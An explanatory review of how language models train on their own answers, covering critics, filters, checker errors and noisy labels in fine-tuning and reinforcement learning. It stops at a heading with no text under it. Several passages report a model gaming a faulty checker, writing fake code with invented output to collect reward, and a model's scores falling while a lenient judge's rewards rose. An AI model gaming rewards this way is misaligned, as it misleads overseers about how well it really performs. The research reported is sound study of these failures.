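# Can a language model clean its own training data? Critique, revision and filtering in self-training

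## How a model trains on its own answers, and where the errors come from

In self-training, a machine-learning model produces outputs and then learns from them as though a person had supplied them. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its outputs in self-training are usually answers, such as solutions to maths problems, computer programs or replies to requests. Developers use the method because good written answers cost much more to obtain than questions. Some of the model's answers are wrong, and unless something removes them, they enter the training data with the rest.

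### The loop

One pass of the loop, called a round, runs as follows.

1. Collect questions without answers.
2. Have the model write one or more answers to each.
3. Judge every answer. The judge can be a person, a program with an answer key, or another model. Here it is mostly the same model in a second role, the critic.
4. Apply a filter, the rule that turns each judgement into a decision to keep the example or drop it.
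5. Train the model on what remains.
6. Start again with the newly trained model, usually on new questions.

Some loops add a revision after step 3, in which the model rewrites its answer using the critique. In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call the abilities to criticise and revise one's own answers "meta-skills". In their system, the model answers, criticises its answer, revises it and then judges the revision. Only revisions that pass are added to the training set.

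Their paper prints a school problem that shows the steps. An alarm goes off three times in a day. The first time it rings 4 times, the second time it rings for three times as long as the first, and the third time for half as long as the second. How many rings in all? The model's first answer was 4 + 3\*3 + 2\*2 = 24, which is wrong twice over, since two of the terms are wrong and the sum as written comes to 17. The critique works out 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 / 2 = 6 and ends with the judgement "incorrect". The revision gives 4 + 12 + 6 = 22. (GPT-4 wrote this particular critique, as a sample for teaching the smaller model to criticise. In the loop proper the model writes its own.)

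The filter that follows is a plain text match. The question and its answer go into the training set only if the word "correct" comes directly after "judgment:" in the critique of the revised answer. If the model had left 24 unchanged and then judged it correct, 24 would have gone into the training set, and no later step in the round would have checked it.

### What training does with a wrong answer

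Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the answers it is given. For a question *p* and a kept answer *r*, training lowers −log P(*r* | *p*), which raises the probability of each token of the answer given the question and the tokens before it. The formula has no term for correctness, so the model is trained to reproduce wrong solutions, and faulty lines in otherwise good ones, just as it is trained to reproduce correct ones. Answers that the filter drops have no effect on training, so dropping a correct answer only loses what the model would have learned from it.

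Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, gives the model no text to copy. The model makes several attempts at a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives the usual formula, in which the push on an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four attempts and one marked correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the rewarded attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the checker passes the wrong answer, 24, and fails the right one, 22, the wrong answer gets the +1.7 and training makes the right answer less likely, whereas fine-tuning would only leave it out.

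### Four kinds of noise

The alarm problem can go bad in four ways, and a check that catches one of them may be useless against the next.

The simplest is a wrong final answer, such as 24. Anyone with an answer key can find it.

A solution can also reach the right answer by faulty steps. Suppose the model takes half of 12 to be 8, then adds 4, 12 and 8 and gets 22. The two errors cancel, so the solution passes a check against the answer key, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model both errors. How often this happens depends heavily on the difficulty of the problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (problems up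 to olympiad level). Those models are old now, so the rates may have changed, but they rose with difficulty for every model in the comparison.

Errors can also come from ill-posed questions. Without the sentence saying that the alarm first rang 4 times, no number is a correct answer, though a model may well give one. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) lists deleting key information as one of five ways to make a maths question unanswerable, along with ambiguous information and conditions that conflict with the real world. The problem matters most when models write the questions too. Lu and colleagues did this in their second and third rounds, generating 10,000 and 15,000 new prompts from a handful of seed examples. According to *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025), machine-written maths questions often contain errors, and models often fail to notice a flawed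 question. Filters meant for noisy synthetic data may also remove legitimate problems, especially the harder ones, according to *FLAMES* (2025).

The last source of error is the check itself, which can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four widely used answer checkers correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the checker, and a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. One checker also accepted wrong answers when the numbers were large. Its tolerance was one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. The critic in self-training is a language model acting as a judge, and such judges tend to err differently from rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting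 correct answers and model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions.

### Random and systematic error

A model may answer the alarm question differently each time, because there is some randomness in how it picks its words. If it writes 22 in fourteen of sixteen attempts and 24 in the other two, the 24 is a random error, and comparing the attempts exposes it. If it writes 24 all sixteen times, the error is systematic, and comparing the attempts doesn't reveal it.

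*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this test. It compares a model's default answer with 15 random samples and calls a wrong answer "self-consistent" if all 16 agree in meaning. Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample on a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The exact counts depend on how random the sampling is, and the paper used a moderate setting. Still, if only the varying errors become rarer with size, a larger share of a bigger model's errors will be ones that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

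Checkers have the same two kinds of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define a checker's error as random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on the question or on what the model wrote. A systematic error does depend on them, as when the checker passes anything containing a certain word. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error, which makes the error rate climb during training. In their experiments on sums of decimal numbers, moderate random error mainly delayed learning, while systematic false accepts left the model stuck at a lower level or made its performance collapse. When the checker passed any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an invented output, and its arithmetic collapsed. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more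 than its rate.

### Four numbers that describe a filter

Lu and colleagues report enough about their first round to fill in a small table. Of the revised answers to about 4,000 GSM8K questions, 29.89% were correct. The filter kept about 1,800, and 44.10% of those were correct. Scaled to 100 answers and rounded:

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong | 25 | 45 | 70 |
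| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Four measures come out of it:

- The **true-accept rate** is the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, here 20 of 30, or 67%.
- The **false-accept rate** is the share of wrong answers that it keeps, 25 of 70, or 36%.
- **Precision** is the share of kept answers that are correct, 20 of 45, or 44%.
- **Yield** is the share of all answers that it keeps, 45%. That this nearly equals the precision is an accident.

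Many papers write "false positive rate" for the false-accept rate, and "false negative rate" for the share of correct answers lost, here 33%.

The two accept rates describe the filter alone, but precision also depends on how accurate the answers were before filtering. Filtering multiplies the odds of right to wrong answers by the ratio of the two rates, which here is about 1.9, so odds of 30 to 70 become 20 to 25. With the same filter, precision would be 88% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 17% for one that is right 10% of the time. Precision is therefore a poor measure of the critic unless the accuracy before filtering is also reported.

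Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, describe a filter by the rates at which it accepts correct and wrong answers, in that order. Using no filter gives (1, 1). An oracle filter, which has access to the true answers, gives (1, 0) and would keep exactly the 30 correct answers in the table above. Any filter with two equal rates shrinks the data without cleaning it. For RLVR with random checker errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats the difference between the rates as what governs learning. When the difference is above zero, the noise mainly slows training, and when it is zero, learning breaks down. The SELF filter's difference is about 0.31. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on harder problems, 500 MATH questions, where a language model used as a checker accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. A rule-based checker with the answer key accepted 89.6%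 of correct answers and no wrong ones.

### From pseudo-labels to SELF

Self-training is much older than language models. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, trace it to work by Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995. In the classical version, a model learns from a small labelled set, labels a large unlabelled one, and trains again on both the real labels and its own "pseudo-labels". The network can overfit to its own wrong labels, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls confirmation bias. The usual defence was to keep only the labels in which the network had high confidence. But according to *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), a fixed high threshold discards most of the new data early in training, and the network may overfit the few real labels it has.

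Self-training can improve a model even without filtering. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, trained a translation model on 100,000 English–German sentence pairs, had it translate about 3.8 million more English sentences, and kept every translation. They trained on these and then on the real pairs. Over three rounds the model gained about 3 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, and more than 6 when they also scrambled the input sentences during training. The gain is surprising because no new information about German enters the loop. In their explanation, noise during training pushes the model to treat similar inputs alike. They illustrated this with a toy task, adding two whole numbers below 100 after seeing only 250 sums. Wrong answers surrounded by nearly right ones tended to improve, but the same mechanism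 made other answers worse. An unfiltered loop can therefore repair isolated errors, but it can also spread errors that come in clusters.

Filtering returned in a stricter form with language models that write out their reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the solutions whose final answer was correct, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with a few worked examples and 68.8% after this training. Zelikman and colleagues note that the filter acts like a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes STaR an approximation to reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a simplified form of methods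 like STaR.

Checking answers against a key doesn't filter out bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. With five options, a guess is right one time in five whatever the argument, and Zelikman and colleagues left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem. When they sampled with more randomness to get more data, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and a worse model. Somebody also has to supply the key. For questions without one, they suggested taking the majority answer among several samples, which works only when the majority is right.

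SELF replaced the answer key with the critic's learned judgement. More than half of the answers its first-round filter kept were wrong (see table), yet test accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.39% to 27.67% in that round.

Replacing the answer key with a critic assumes, as Feng and colleagues state openly, that telling good examples from bad is easier than producing good ones. One of their experiments shows that this does not automatically hold when a model judges itself. They trained a small network to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it propose 50 candidate solutions per problem. In 60.4% of cases at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth, but the candidate the network rated most probable was that close in only 19.2% of cases, slightly fewer than when the network produced a single answer.

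A written critique might work better than a raw probability, and there are signs that solving and judging draw on somewhat different abilities. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a tutor built on GPT-4 failed a problem and then correctly judged every step of a reference solution to be sound. In other cases it solved the problem but identified the wrong step as the first error in a given solution. The first kind of case is limited evidence, because a critic that approves of everything would also have passed the reference solution. The tutor was also not judging its own work in either kind of case. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call self-critique circular. They write that correction gets worse when critic and writer share blind spots, and that internal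 feedback cannot supply a fact the model lacks. In self-training the critic and the writer are the same network, so a model that got an answer wrong may also fail to see that it is wrong.

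## How much harm wrong training examples do

If the critic misses the same kinds of errors the writer makes, some wrong examples will stay in the training data. Published estimates of their effect range from almost no harm to leaving the model worse than it was before training. Much of this variation depends on whether training has the model copy an answer, rewards it for agreeing with the answer, or shows it the answer as a hint. The best evidence comes from experiments that put a known share of errors into the training data and compare the result with training on clean data.

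### Copying wrong answers

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, including the wrong ones, and this can do serious harm on tasks with short answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training labels for three older models on three tasks. One task was to judge whether a review is positive or negative. Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, scored 94.4% on it after clean training, 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 57.7% with 40% flipped, which was below the 70.0% it had scored before any fine-tuning. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference. Some results were erratic (Llama-2 did much worse at answering questions with 30% wrong answers than with 40%), so single figures deserve little weight. Overall, though, wrong labels did far more damage than untidy input.

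The fall was probably so steep because, with only two possible labels, every error gives the same wrong answer. By contrast, Llama-2 lost less than 2 points of BLEU when the experimenters replaced 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences, which have no common pattern for a model to learn.

By contrast, models can learn from worked solutions even when the final answers are wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. Fine-tuning base models (models without instruction training) only on solutions with wrong final answers gave 94.7% of the gain from solutions with correct answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on the failed solutions of a smaller reasoning model. Qwen's average score rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, a larger gain than from training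 on all of the smaller model's solutions. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers were better training material than correct solutions written by people.

*Shape of Thought* offers two reasons why training on wrong answers can still help. Text from a model is closer to what the student model would write, and a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many sound steps. A solution to the alarm problem that ends in 24 may still set up the problem correctly, and fine-tuning teaches the student that part too. This may be why SELF's first round helped even though more than half of the kept answers were wrong.

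The reverse combination, wrong steps with a right answer, is harder to notice. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned models on such pairs. These models scored highest on final answers, while models trained on correct steps did better on the steps. A test of final answers alone would have favoured the faulty data. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) compares wrong steps, wrong answers and both together across 361 training configurations (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). It uses six kinds of error, placed in the first or last equation, at rates from 10 to 100%. As its title states, reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning restores the reasoning.

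It is doubtful how far the encouraging results on failed solutions apply to self-training. In those experiments, a different model wrote the solutions, so the student could learn a way of reasoning from them as well as answers. A model trained on its own solutions already reasons in that style, so it is left to learn only their content, including the errors.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

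In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a wrong entry in the answer key can earn a reward only if some attempt matches it. Training could therefore plausibly tolerate some errors, and in 2025 several groups reported that it tolerates many. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) summarises their claims. Shao and colleagues trained with a key that supposedly contained only wrong answers and scored within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lv and colleagues reported large gains with up to 40% of the rewards flipped at random. If wholly wrong labels did so little harm, a self-training loop would have little need to filter its data.

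Zhu and Kang re-examined Shao and colleagues' key, which was made up of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced and a checker had rejected. Of the 20 entries they looked at closely, 8 were correct. Some of these were for problems with several valid answers, where the original key listed only one. Others were right answers that the checker had rejected because they were written in a different form.

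The researchers then cleaned the whole set by removing problems whose supposedly wrong answer was actually correct. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed. A final hand check of 100 cases found no errors in GPT-5's judgments. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

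Trained on this set, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from AIME and AMC, two American math competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. So training with an entirely wrong answer key still improves the model, but perhaps only by teaching it the answer format. When the key consisted of random whole numbers, the model ended well below its starting point, presumably because only lucky guesses were rewarded.

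The damage grew with the share of wrong answers. Scores were 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the answer key was wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of it was wrong. Zhu and Kang found no harmless level in between.

The 16% of entries that were correct could have hidden much of the harm from the wrong ones, because they amount to about 2,500 problems and RLVR can improve a model substantially with very few. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems and raised its MATH-500 score by nearly 30 points. The comparison is loose because the wrong entries in Shao and colleagues' data worked against the correct ones.

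The most worrying part of Zhu and Kang's study for self-training is the training record, in which the model collected 149% more reward on the wrong answer key than on the right one. The wrong entries were its own earlier mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. Its output became less varied, and given several tries at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", a long-standing complaint about pseudo-labels.

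Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made, arguably a more realistic case than a wholly wrong answer key. They used BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions, each paired with a SQL database query that should answer it. They checked 600 of its training examples and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original 600 than on the corrected 600. The test set's own errors had been corrected too.

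Zhu and Kang tested five training methods designed to tolerate noise, using the maths data with half the answers in the key wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data, including the one they gave the true error rate.

### Random flips cancel, systematic ones do not

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much less harm in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem comes with three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that an attempt passes. The results for each problem form a grid, with a row for every attempt and a column for every test. They flipped passes and failures in this grid in four ways, each with a probability of 10%. The table gives the best score that each of two models reached on 90 held-out problems, scored using correct test results.

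| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One attempt, on all tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the order is tentative. Still, the same 10% noise seems to do more harm when it changes how attempts at the same problem rank.

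The most detailed results are for whole-grid flips. Late in training, Qwen3 8B stayed within about 1 point of its clean score at flip rates up to 20%, and lost 2 points at 30%. The intervals are wide. At 20%, the true difference could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and that range covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. The best score was 8 points below clean at 40% and 30 points below at 50%.

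A short calculation explains why such flips do so little harm. Write A = (*r* − *m*) / sd for the push that RLVR gives an attempt with reward *r*, in a group with average *m* and standard deviation sd. Flipping the whole grid turns every reward *r* into 1 − *r*. The average *m* becomes 1 − *m*, and the standard deviation stays as it was. The new push is

((1 − *r*) − (1 − *m*)) / sd = −(*r* − *m*) / sd = −A.

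If the flip happens with probability *p*, the expected push is

(1 − *p*)A + *p*(−A) = (1 − 2*p*)A.

With *p* = 20%, the pushes of +1.7 and −0.6 from the alarm example shrink to an expected +1.0 and −0.35. They still point the right way, but training takes smaller steps on average. At 50%, the expected pushes are zero, although a small push remained in the experiment because attempts without a code block received a fixed penalty that the flips didn't change. The formula holds for one fixed group of attempts. Plesner and colleagues point out that RLVR also clips large updates, so the simple scaling no longer holds.

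The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are drawn afresh each time a question comes up. With 100 questions, ten passes through them and *p* = 20%, each question then gets about eight correct pushes and two reversed ones, a net of six in the right direction. If the checker is instead wrong about the same 20 questions every time, the other 80 get ten correct pushes each, and those 20 get ten reversed pushes each. The net total over all questions is 600 either way, so the factor 1 − 2*p* is the same in both cases. But in the second case the errors never cancel on the questions where they occur, and the model learns the wrong answers to those 20 questions as strongly as it learns the right answers to the rest.

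Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled flips do not model such blind spots. They came closer to real ones by having a language model predict whether each test would pass, with one training run per judge. Qwen3 8B reached 0.900 with clean training and 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion, it reached 0.704, then declined to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's predicted passes were wrong. A model learning to satisfy a lenient judge would produce this pattern, but the two judges graded different models' outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

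Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues also support this. Only systematic false accepts caused plateaus and collapses, while systematic false rejections had roughly the same effect as random noise. Plesner and colleagues' runs with unequal error rates cannot confirm this difference, because in that design a false accept or a false rejection alone gave every attempt in the group the same reward. Such groups provided no training signal, and exchanging the two rates made no difference. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false accepts that come from existing test suites and are tied to particular tasks. It notes that the MBPP tests have limited coverage, so even the clean baseline of 0.900 may include programs that pass by luck.

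### Wrong labels that the model would produce itself

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separate two kinds of wrong label in RLVR. An inactive label is one the model never produces. No attempt matches it, all attempts get the same reward, and the question is wasted. An active label is one that the model does sometimes produce, so training rewards it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with each kind. For the active kind they replaced the correct label, during training, with a wrong answer the model had just given. These are the average scores on six maths tests, where the untrained model had 24.8:

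| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Even 10% active labels did substantial harm. Raising the share to 70% added little more, but at 90% the model scored lower than before training. In the middle of the table, active and inactive labels have similar effects on maths, but on three tests of other subjects, at 50%, the model scored 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones.

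The flat middle may arise partly because correct labels also help the model on wrongly labelled questions. Early in training, the model's majority answers improved at a similar pace on both groups, and the wrongly labelled group fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues use this to repair labels. They replace a label with the majority answer if that answer has led through most of training and its share of the attempts has been growing. With half the labels wrong and active, this raised the maths average from 35.5 to 41.9. With 90% wrong, the average reached only 25.1, about the same as the untrained model's. The method needs enough correct labels for the right answers to become the majority before wrong ones do.

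Rahman and colleagues made their false labels even more like the errors of a self-training loop. They sampled 96 attempts from the model at each selected question and used its most frequent wrong answer as a fixed new label. They found less harm than Zhu and Kang did. With up to 30% of 2,048 labels replaced, most models performed close to how they did with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models got worse from 50% on, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles that their earlier training had hardly covered.

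The damage from wrong labels depends on the model as well as the data. On maths, Llama's training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising the labels whether or not they were right. Its written steps also supported its answers less often. Rahman and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter base Llama on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. After that, it improved even with 70% of the labels wrong.

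There are two reasons not to take the 70% at face value. First, some of the labels counted as false may be true. Rahman and colleagues identified wrong answers in maths and science with Math-Verify, a program that Zhu and Kang also used but thought insufficient alone. If such a program rejects a frequent answer, one would expect that answer to sometimes be correct but written in an unfamiliar form. Second, the figure depends on what counts as "close". A loss of 2 or 3 points can look like tolerance on a training curve, but Zhu and Kang count the same loss as harm.

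### Showing the answer instead of copying it

A wrong answer does less damage if training never treats it as the target. *On-Policy Self-Training* (OPST; Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) is based on this idea. The model starts with only topic names, such as "abstract algebra", and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The method uses the reasoning and answer only as a hint.

Training then works as follows.

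1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the question and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the question, the hint and the student's attempt. At every token of the attempt, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those tokens.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a slow moving average, so that one bad batch cannot change it much. Without the averaging, almost the whole gain disappeared.

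Suppose the hint for the alarm problem wrongly gives 24, and the student has just written "half of 12 is". Fine-tuning on the hint would raise the probability of 24 even if the model could already halve 12 correctly. The teacher's context includes 24, but if the teacher can halve 12, it will still put most of its probability on 6, and the student will keep its correct step. In Sick and colleagues' account, an error in the hint shifts the target only as far as the error is plausible to the model. They also chose a measure of the difference between student and teacher that has an upper limit, so that a single token on which the two disagree completely cannot dominate the update.

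To test this, they replaced a share of the answers with wrong ones and trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, both ways. They switched off the filters that OPST normally applies to its questions, so even the 0% row includes any errors the model made itself. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which the model scored 37.5% before this training.

| Answers replaced | Fine-tuning on the answer | Answer as a hint |
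|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

Fine-tuning lost 5.7 points, while OPST lost 1.9. Fine-tuning fell below the untrained model when between a quarter and a half of the training examples were wrong. Repeated runs of the normal version had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the small differences between rows in the last column mean little, but the difference between the columns is clear.

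With three quarters of the answers wrong, OPST scored 40.8, which is about what it achieves without any information from the answers. It reached 40.6 with no hint and 40.2 with a hint from another question on the same topic, though those runs had the filters on, so the comparison is not exact. The teacher was probably ignoring most of the bad hints, and the remaining gain came from following an averaged copy of the model. Wrong answers remove the benefit of the hint but do not seem to make OPST worse than it is with no hint.

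The protection is also likely to be weakest against errors the model finds plausible, which are the errors that matter most in self-training. If the hint is the wrong answer 24 and the teacher also finds 24 plausible, the student learns 24. Sick and colleagues concede that consistent errors still enter training.

With the filters on and no answers deliberately replaced, three methods were trained on the same generated data. The model scored 38.3% on MMLU when it learned to copy the answers, 37.3% when it was rewarded for agreeing with them, and 47.7% when the teacher saw them as a hint. On MMLU, the hint had this advantage only when the model answered straight away. When the model could reason in writing first, it started at 69.9% and all three methods ended between 70.7% and 71.1%. On grade-school word problems, the hint still did clearly better than either alternative, even with written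 reasoning.

### Where the disagreements come from

The most striking claim, that RLVR hardly needs correct labels, comes from flawed data. The supposedly wrong answer key contained some correct answers, and once Zhu and Kang removed them, training on the key helped no more than rewarding formatting. The same flaw may have inflated the 70% that Rahman and colleagues report for Qwen, though nobody has rechecked those labels in the same way.

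Plesner and colleagues studied a different kind of noise from Zhu and Kang, so their results do not really conflict. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards afresh each time the model saw a problem, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favoured and kept them the same throughout training. Yang and colleagues' table shows how much the kind of noise can matter for the same model, data and method, at least at the extremes.

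The training method accounts for the difference between the two columns in the OPST test, where the questions and wrong answers were the same. It does not explain why fine-tuning on failed solutions helped in some experiments while fine-tuning on wrong answers hurt in those by Sick and colleagues. The more likely reason is that a failed solution from another model is mostly sound reasoning with a wrong ending, while a swapped answer contains nothing useful.

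A self-training loop with its own critic will mostly produce the unfavourable kind of error. The wrong answers that get past the critic are ones the model tends to produce, and it will probably accept them again on the next pass. The losses that Zhu and Kang measured, and those in Yang and colleagues' active column, are therefore a better guide for planning an RLVR loop than the 20% that Plesner and colleagues found nearly harmless.

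## Teaching the model to criticise its own answers

Whether the critic can catch the writer's errors depends partly on how it learned to judge. In SELF, it learned from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one being trained. Later methods don't use a stronger model, but most still need outside information, usually the correct answers to the training questions.

### What SELF's model learned from GPT-4

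Lu and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. Before any self-training, they taught it in three steps to criticise and revise its own answers.

1. Vicuna answered 3,500 questions from GSM8K and 2,000 from other collections of school maths problems.
2. GPT-4 received each question with Vicuna's answer. Its instructions were to analyse the answer step by step, judge it "correct" or "incorrect", and then repeat it if correct or improve it if not.
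3. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on the resulting records. Each has four parts: the prompt *p*, Vicuna's answer *r*, GPT-4's critique *f* and the revised answer *r′*.

Training lowers the sum of three terms, averaged over the records:

−log P(*f* | *p*, *r*) − log P(*r′* | *p*, *r*, *f*) − β log P(*r′* | *p*)

In the alarm problem, *r* is the answer 24 and *r′* is 22. The first term trains the model to write GPT-4's critique given the question and 24. The second trains it to write 22 given the question, 24 and the critique. The third, weighted by β, trains it to write 22 given only the question. No term trains the model to write 24, which appears only as input.

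GPT-4's critique in this example gives the right verdict and total but misidentifies the error. According to the critique, the response "correctly interprets the problem" and goes wrong in the final calculation, but two of the terms in the sum were already wrong. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce this diagnosis along with the verdict. The filter uses only the verdict, but the model bases its revision on the whole critique.

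### What the 72% measures

After this phase and one round of self-training, the critic marked 72% of wrong answers to GSM8K test questions as wrong. Lu and colleagues compared it with a reward model, which rates an answer with a single number instead of a written judgement. They trained the reward model on pairs of original and revised answers from the same records, assuming each revision was better. The reward model identified only 24% of the wrong answers.

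The critic labelled 72% of the wrong answers incorrect. A reward model only produces scores, so Lu and colleagues counted a wrong answer as identified if it scored lower than correct answers did. If that means comparing one wrong answer with one correct one, guessing would succeed half the time, well above the reward model's 24%. The reward model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote the better answer wherever the two answers in a pair differed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that written critiques beat numerical scores in general.

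The 72% also leaves out the correct answers. A critic that called every answer incorrect would score 100% on this measure and leave nothing to train on. The answers in this test came from a sister model, trained only on GPT-4's revised answers, which was right about a quarter of the time. So take 25 correct answers and 75 wrong ones. The critic lets 28% of the wrong ones through, which is 21. Precision then depends on how many of the correct ones it keeps:

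| Share of correct answers kept | Answers kept in total | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 52% |
| 67% | 38 | 44% |
| 28% | 28 | 25% |

In the last row the filter is useless, although the critic still catches 72% of the errors. Lu and colleagues do not report what share of correct answers the filter keeps on this test. Their first-round training data imply a true-accept rate of 67%, but they also imply a false-accept rate of 36% rather than 28%. Those data come from different questions, and the filter was judging revised answers, so the critic had already had one chance to remove the errors it could detect.

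### How much of it is distillation

Most of SELF's early gains came from distillation, which is training a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. Vicuna scored 16.43% on GSM8K as released and 24.49% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's revised answers alone. Using the full records, including critiques, raised the score to 25.39%, and one round of self-training raised it to 27.67%. About four fifths of this gain came before the model had trained on any data of its own.

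More help from GPT-4 also improved the score more than extra rounds of self-training did. With GPT-4's critiques and revisions for 7,500 questions, the model scored 31.23% before any self-training. With only 3,500 questions, it had reached 29.64% after three rounds. Self-training still helped with the larger set, where one round raised the score to 35.43%.

Lu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Accuracy before self-training was similar, at 24.84% with GPT-3.5 and 25.39% with GPT-4. One round of self-training then raised it by 2.28 points with GPT-4's critiques, to 27.67%, but by only 0.27 points with GPT-3.5's, to 25.11%. The final difference is about 26 problems on a test of roughly 1,000, so it could partly be luck. It is what we would expect if the critic learns its standard of judgement from its teacher and self-training depends on that standard.

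SELF's filter therefore partly reproduces GPT-4's judgement in a smaller model. The loop needed GPT-4 to start, though its later rounds run without it. Someone training a small model can pay for critiques from a large one, but the developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to get them from. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), most fine-tuning of critics has relied on a stronger model for its training data.

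### Reference solutions in place of a stronger model

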